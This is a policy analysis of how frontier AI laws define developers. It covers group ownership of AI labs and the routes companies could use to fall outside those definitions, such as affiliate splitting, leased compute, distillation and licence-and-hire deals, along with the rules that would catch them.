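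DeepMind's history suggests that a parent company will respect a laboratory's autonomy until the laboratory's models become important to the rest of the business, which is also when a safety regulator would most want the laboratory to be able to refuse its parent's demands. One case can't show that a legal duty would have worked better, but British lenders also didn't count separation in ring-fenced banks' favour until the law required it.

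### Safety, competition and tax

| Aim | Ban on owning both | Separate company in the group | Duties on the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Makes the developer easy to identify, but the businesses that use the model need duties too | Gives one board control of the weights, but sister companies need duties too | Reaches internal use and every product, but needs someone in charge of the models |
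| Competition | Removes the reason to favour the group's own AI | Makes favouring easier to see | Depends on rules against favouring and on enforcing them |
| Tax or fees | Replaces internal prices with real ones | Provides accounts, but they depend on internal prices | Needs a formula to divide the group's income |

A ban has a drawback for safety, because the sold-off laboratory would have to rely on its models for all its income. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without the best one. A developer with other income can more easily afford to delay a release. Still, belonging to a conglomerate evidently doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Google postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro several times in 2026, but engineers blamed the model's weak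 coding abilities, and staff described 60-hour weeks in a race to catch up.

For safety, the best approach is to place duties on the whole group, with a model company inside it that holds the weights and deals with the regulator. The parent's guarantee and the sister companies' duties would matter more than strict separation between the companies. A legislator worried mainly about competition could reasonably prefer a ban on common ownership, particularly of cloud computing and models, because no contract between sister companies makes the parent indifferent to which of them earns the profit. A ban would be costly, and a rule against favouring the group's own AI would be sensible to try first.

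Collecting a fee would be the weakest reason for a government to order a separation. The government could base the fee on the computing the group uses for AI, which would avoid having to set a price for Gemini. Basing it on a separate company's income would require moving thousands of employees and billions of dollars of contracts, which would be expensive, and the group could still change that income by adjusting what Search pays for Gemini.

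## How could frontier AI work be moved out of scope, and which rules would catch it?

A law that puts duties on a whole group gives the group a reason to move its AI work outside the law's definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected companies to try this with their spending trigger, for example by dividing research among subsidiaries. They were not very worried, because courts already have ways to deal with companies that use legal structures in bad faith, and because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier that an attempt to evade the law would probably be obvious.

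A regulator would probably notice a crude attempt, such as Alphabet splitting its AI laboratory into five companies a week before a law took effect. But it may not be able to stop an arrangement it has noticed. In the 1980s the Fed knew which companies owned nonbank banks, and the Supreme Court still wouldn't let it regulate them as banks. Most ways out of a frontier AI law also have ordinary business uses, such as cheaper finance or faster hiring, so outsiders may not know whether the law had anything to do with an arrangement. The number of companies to watch may also grow. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected many more companies to produce frontier models if progress came to depend less on ever-larger pretraining runs.

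The table separates what companies have done from why they did it. None of the examples shows a developer escaping a frontier AI law, which is unsurprising because California's took effect only in January 2026.

| Route | Have companies done it? | Did they do it to escape a law? | Closest matching rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dividing spending among affiliates | Documented: groups often spread work over several subsidiaries | Hypothetical | Counting companies under common control |
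| Renting computing, or using outside financing vehicles | Documented | Hypothetical | Multi-year spending windows, which catch only part of it |
| Keeping counted compute low, for example by distillation | Documented as a training method | Hypothetical | Counting compute across all stages |
| Hiring a team and licensing its technology | Documented | Alleged of Nvidia, under competition law | Treating the deal as a merger |
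| Keeping a model internal | Documented | Hypothetical | Duties that start with training |
| Moving development abroad | Documented for tax, in other technology | Hypothetical | Coverage wherever people use the model |

### Dividing the work among companies

The best-known legal tool Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss is veil piercing. A court can make a shareholder pay its company's debts if the shareholder treated the company as an extension of itself, for example by draining its money, and if respecting the legal separation would be unjust. Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 American decisions found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 percent of them. A regulator should expect a lower success rate against a large technology group, because Thompson could count only disputes that reached a written decision, and he found no case in which a court made the shareholders of a publicly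 traded company pay.

Veil piercing also serves a different purpose. Courts use it to decide who pays a subsidiary's debts, not whether a subsidiary that spends $600 million falls under a law with a $1 billion threshold. Substantive consolidation, another of their examples, doesn't determine that either. It lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies.

The integrated enterprise test in employment law is more useful because courts use it to decide which companies' employees to count together. The main federal law against job discrimination covers employers with at least 15 employees, so a worker at a company with ten can argue that the company and its parent are really one employer. Courts then consider whether the two share operations, managers, owners and control over hiring and firing. Workers routinely make this argument, but courts disagree about the test. In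 *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the four factors as too vague. It said it would still combine companies if a business had split itself up to stay below the minimum, which is what Ball and Ramakrishnan fear. The worker, or an AI regulator borrowing the rule, would have to prove that purpose.

A legislature can avoid most of this litigation by counting affiliates from the start, as the state AI laws do. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers "an individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion a year but doesn't mention affiliates. A group that split $1.8 billion of research equally among three laboratories would fall outside it unless a court combined them. Adding "together with its affiliates" would fix this. The FRONTIER Act includes those words, but its definition of an affiliate needs revision.

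Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its platform services to get below the Act's thresholds, and the Commission can still designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper. The ban covers contractual and technical divisions as well as corporate ones. A similar rule for AI would apply to a group that kept all its research in one company but recorded a single training run as two.

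California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), had nearly the same clause as New York's early draft. The clause would have required courts to hold affiliates jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. This is stronger than ordinary veil piercing, because a court that finds both conditions has to act, but it too deals with subsidiaries that can't pay, not with what the law covers.

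The clause would have mattered more in California than in New York, because SB 1047 tied its main penalties to the market price of the compute used to train the model. The maximum was 10 percent of that price for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and 30 percent for a later one. For a model trained with $500 million of compute, the maximum penalties would have been $50 million and $150 million. New York caps most penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

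Disclosure can help if a group transfers its laboratory to friendly investors whose backers are unknown. New York requires a large developer to file a statement naming its owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list anyone who held at least 5 percent in the preceding five years, so a former owner stays visible for some time after a sale. Publicly traded groups don't have to list former owners. The fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, but a large developer also can't lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement.

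### Renting the machines

Renting chips doesn't reduce the number of operations a developer uses, so it doesn't affect the result of a compute test, but it can greatly affect the result of a spending test.

Technology groups increasingly let outsiders own the data centres they use. Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80 percent of the joint venture building its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and that Meta would lease the site. Such a deal spreads the cost over many years and leaves much of the borrowing to someone else, so a group may well choose it without thinking about AI law.

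The effect under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, would be the same whatever the motive. The imaginary group spent $3 billion on researchers and data and $12 billion on a shared data centre. With 70 percent of the data centre counted as AI, its AI spending was $11.4 billion, which put it in the strictest tier, starting at $10 billion over 36 months. If outside investors had bought the data centre and leased it to the group for $2 billion a year, the group would have paid $6 billion over 36 months, of which $4.2 billion would count as AI. Its total would then be $7.2 billion, below the strictest tier, even though it was doing the same research on the same machines.

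A common-control rule wouldn't catch a developer that leases a data centre from investors, because the investors really do own it. The bill's 36-month window wouldn't catch the lease either, since a long lease spreads the payments over a much longer period. The window would catch spending split across calendar years. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, a developer could spend $900 million in November and December and another $900 million in January and February without passing $1 billion in either calendar year. A 36-month total, recalculated every month, would include all $1.8 billion.

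The simplest way to keep companies from using leases to move AI work out of scope is to multiply the computing used for AI by a market price, as SB 1047 did in its cost test. Owned and leased machines would then produce the same figure.

SB 1047 would also have required the operator of a large computing cluster to identify any customer that used enough computing to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would have had to keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. The bill applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that minimum, running at full speed, would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. The records could have revealed a developer that trained a model on rented chips without disclosing it.

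Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI, favoured light customer checks of this kind. They warned that heavier rules might push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which are harder to monitor. They also compared the checks to the rule that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, which many people avoid by splitting large sums into smaller ones. A developer could similarly rent from three cloud companies, none of which supplied enough computing to trigger a check. Congress made it a crime in 1986 to split bank transactions to avoid the report, and a customer-check law could likewise ban splitting computing rentals to avoid a check.

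### What counts towards 10^26 operations

The American laws and the FRONTIER Act also count the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay out of scope by training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, declaring it finished, and then improving it as much as it likes.

A developer can get around the rule through distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student starts from scratch, so the teacher isn't an earlier version of it, and the definitions don't clearly count the teacher's training toward the student's total. Distillation is an ordinary way to make a cheap model, and developers used it long before these laws existed. Nobody has shown that a developer chose it to stay below a threshold.

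Industry and outside researchers disagree about how much of a project to count. Casper and colleagues would count nearly everything. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out repeated work and discarded versions. The difference can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a developer uses the following amounts to make a student model.

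| Work | Operations | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training run | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Work repeated after crashes | 0.5 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Versions the developer abandoned | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Running the teacher to write examples | 1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Training the teacher | 9 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

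Under the Forum's approach, the total is 8.5 × 10^25 and the student isn't a frontier model. Under Casper and colleagues' approach, the total is 2.1 × 10^26, more than twice the threshold. As written, the state laws are closer to the Forum's approach because they list only the first two kinds of work.

If the purpose is to estimate how dangerous the student is, the industry has a point about crashes and abandoned versions, which add little to the finished model's abilities. It has a much weaker case for ignoring the teacher's training, because developers distil to pass on the teacher's abilities. But a rule that counted every teacher's training in full would cover far too much. If a small company bought a few thousand answers from a frontier model to train a customer-service bot, the bot would count as a "frontier model". Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that anyone can get for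 free, and accept reasonable estimates when a developer buys answers from someone else's system. A law could count the teacher's training only if the same group made both models, or if the teacher generated most of the student's training data.

The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 dealt with student models more directly. It also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 (Bullock et al., 2024, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*). A good student would have met that test however little compute it used. Legislators removed the test after critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation. The final bill had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, but it applied only to changes in an existing model's weights, so it wouldn't have covered a student trained from scratch.

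Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two other questions that could become more important than distillation. The first is how to count computing for models that may keep learning after release. If a law counted all the computing used to run them, almost any popular model would eventually pass the threshold, but if it counted none, a developer could release a model early and let it finish learning in use. The second arises because developers are trying to automate their own research. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a second model below the threshold, it is unclear whether the second model is covered too. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states will answer these questions differently, so that the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another, and that regulators will have to audit training records to find out which developers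 are close to the threshold.

Two companies could also train a model in turns. Suppose one uses 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and the other adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which would make it a frontier model in California and New York. But both states define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, so neither company would qualify.

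New York and Illinois could treat the pair as one "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase that was also in SB 1047 but is not in California's current law. Casper and colleagues propose a clearer definition of a developer that includes several legal entities in a formal partnership. They would also count the cost of a model that the same developer had published within, say, the previous six months, so that nobody could exclude the cost of a half-finished model by giving it away.

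A developer can also choose methods that score low on whichever measure the law uses. Casper and colleagues point out that examples written by people are expensive but use no computing, while machine-written ones are cheap but use plenty of it. This is part of their case for letting either cost or compute alone bring a developer under a law.

### Hiring the team and licensing the model

In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had trained its own models and built the chatbot Pi, but didn't buy the company. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any claims over the hiring. It also extended Inflection's credit and agreed to lend some of the engineers back for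 a transition period. Inflection continued as a separate company.

Britain's merger law defines an enterprise by its activities rather than as a legal entity, so the CMA could review the deal despite this structure. The CMA considered whether Microsoft had acquired enough to carry on what Inflection had been doing. It decided that the team was the core of any business developing such models, because the technology quickly goes out of date without people to improve it. With the licence, the team could continue Inflection's product plans inside Microsoft. The CMA therefore treated the deal as a merger, and said hiring a team with the relevant know-how might qualify even without other assets.

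The CMA then cleared the Inflection deal in September 2024, because Inflection had very few users and its rivals didn't see it as much of a threat. The wide definition gave the CMA the power to review the deal but didn't change the result.

The evidence about Microsoft's motives is mixed. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for the whole company because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and didn't want Pi, its users or its trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent". Other documents suggested additional motives, which the published decision leaves out.

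British merger law is unusually broad. The law firm Weil explains that it recognises three levels of control, and that the lowest, material influence, is enough for a merger review. When the CMA assessed the Inflection deal, it counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's products because Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI through its 2019 investment. But in May 2024 the CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) ended one day after its formal launch, with a decision that Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral didn't qualify for review.

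In a similar deal in December 2025, the chip designer Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. The US Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review, according to a New York Times report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Companies must report large mergers in advance, and regulators can block them, but a licence and some job offers look like ordinary business. Stanciuc thinks the case may be hard to prove, because the test in competition law is generally whether control has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control.

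The price gives some support to the suspicion. Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, puts it at $17 billion, while Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* reports that a shareholder lawsuit puts it at roughly $20 billion. Groq was valued at about $7 billion before the deal, according to 许's *规避反垄断审查？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Nvidia therefore paid more than twice the value of the whole company for a licence that Groq can also sell to others. Demand for such chips may have risen since the valuation, but the price still suggests that Nvidia got most of what it would have wanted from a purchase. Nvidia presents the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs.

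The case also tests the idea that evasion would be obvious. Nvidia announced the licence, two senators complained about deals of this kind, and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission said in January that his agency was reviewing them. Nine months after the announcement, the Justice Department was still investigating and wasn't expected to seek to undo the deal. The two former shareholders suing Groq's directors for not giving shareholders a vote may get an answer sooner.

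Groq makes chips, but companies use the same structure for AI models. The same site reported in August 2026 that Nvidia planned to pay $6 billion to license the models of the AI developer Poolside, invest another $1 billion and hire more than 100 of its staff.

No AI law treats a deal to license a model and hire its team as a change of developer. Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a technology group with $200 billion in revenue has never trained one that large. If the group buys the start-up, the state laws add the two revenues together, and the start-up becomes a large frontier developer that must publish a safety framework. If the group instead licenses the model and hires the team, the start-up remains a small frontier developer but loses the people who understood the model. The group isn't a developer at all, because it has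 trained nothing above the threshold. It can offer the model to hundreds of millions of people without either company having to publish a framework.

This gap may not last long, because the group becomes a large frontier developer once its new team starts training a model above the threshold, but even a year is a long time for a frontier model. New York's law requires a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, but a non-exclusive licence doesn't change ownership. Legislators could follow the CMA's approach and transfer the developer's duties to any company that takes on most of its team and gains the right to modify the model.

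### Staying inside the company or going abroad

Keeping a model internal is the best-documented route, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for months before releasing it, but it is also the least useful for avoiding coverage. In the three states, a company becomes a frontier developer by training the model, even if it never releases it. Keeping the model internal mainly avoids the public transparency report.

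SB 1047 would have left developers less to gain from keeping a model internal. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could have used it only for training, evaluation and legal compliance, even if no one outside the company used it.

The FRONTIER Act may have a gap for models still in training. A frontier model must be a foundation model, which the bill defines as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A company that uses its model across offices in several states would probably meet this definition without selling access to anyone, but nobody has yet used a model that is still in training. A developer qualifies under the bill when it has "initiated the training", but a company could argue that there was no frontier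 model to train yet. A court would probably reject that argument because it would leave those words with almost no effect. Copying the state laws' phrase "intends to use" would remove the doubt.

Companies have moved rights to valuable technology abroad for tax reasons, as Amazon did to Luxembourg and Facebook to Ireland. No developer is known to have moved frontier training abroad to escape a safety law, which would be harder because the developer would also have to move researchers and chips and secure electricity there. American export rules introduced in 2022, and changed repeatedly since, also restrict where the most advanced chips can go, as Caputo describes.

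Moving abroad wouldn't take a developer out of scope if it kept its American customers. New York's law covers any model that operates even partly in the state, wherever the developer trained it. The FRONTIER Act refers to foreign commerce, so it would cover a model that a Dublin subsidiary trained and Americans used. The EU's rules apply to any model that a company places on the European market, whichever country the company is in.

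None of these laws clearly covers an American group whose foreign subsidiary trains a model, keeps it abroad and uses it only there. Someone could still steal the model's weights, and a model that escaped its developer's control wouldn't stay in one country. Congress could make the American parent responsible for the models its subsidiaries train anywhere, much as the Fed supervises the foreign subsidiaries of American banks. A group could then avoid this responsibility only by moving its headquarters or selling the subsidiary.

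### The price of a broad rule

Legislators can't list every way around a law in advance, so they sometimes give a regulator a general power against evasion. Section 113(c) of the Dodd-Frank Act, for example, covers companies that are organised or operate in a way that evades the law. It lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of federal regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, put such a company's financial activities under the Fed's supervision. The Council must also find that the company could threaten financial stability, and two-thirds of its members, including the chair, must agree. The company's other businesses stay outside the Fed's supervision. The Council doesn't appear ever to have used this power, so it is hard to know whether it deters anyone.

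A similar power over AI would help with leases, student models and licence-and-hire deals, all of which can fall outside a definition without breaking any rule. It would also make companies less certain about what the law requires. A group that leases a data centre to save money could face an investigation into its motives, and would need to keep records of why it chose the lease. Large groups can afford this, but a start-up that distils a student model because it can't afford a bigger one would also have to explain its choice, with far fewer lawyers to help.

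Rules that don't depend on motive catch some companies by accident. Suppose an investment fund controls a hospital chain with $2 billion in revenue and an AI start-up with $20 million. Because the two are under common control, the start-up becomes a large frontier developer in the three states as soon as it begins a big enough training run, even if the hospitals give it no money. An "acting in concert" rule could have worse effects. Twenty universities and small companies that pool their computing to train an open model might count as one developer, with no agreement about which of them has to write the safety framework. A legislature could limit both problems by letting the regulator exempt companies that show they are independent in practice.

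Federal agencies also have less freedom to fill gaps in a definition than they did a few years ago. Bullock and colleagues give the example of a 2010 rule on the energy efficiency of "small electric motors". The Department of Energy decided that the phrase included motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. The department won in 2011 because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so a court would now choose the reading it found more convincing. If an agency decided on its own that "training" included training a teacher model, a court might reject that reading.

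Congress can largely avoid this problem by expressly telling the agency to define a term. But Bullock and colleagues explain that Congress has to give the agency at least some guidance, and that the Supreme Court may soon demand more. In recent cases the Court has also wanted clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic importance. These federal doctrines don't govern how state courts read state laws, so New York's new office may have more room to interpret its statute than a federal regulator would.

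Making new rules is also slow, and developers can change a training method much faster. An agency usually has to publish a proposal, collect comments and respond to them, which can take several months to several years, and a White House review can add several more months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it tightened limits on selling AI chips to China without the usual 30-day wait.

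In the meantime, a threshold can become outdated, as happened with American export controls on supercomputers. The rules defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and Bullock and colleagues judge that the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

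The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute thresholds but not lower them or replace compute with a better measure. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years. As hardware gets cheaper, companies newly above them will press for increases, often with good reason. Each increase would leave more room below the thresholds for student models. The Under Secretary might not be able to reverse a mistaken increase, because a company could argue that repealing it is the same as lowering the threshold.
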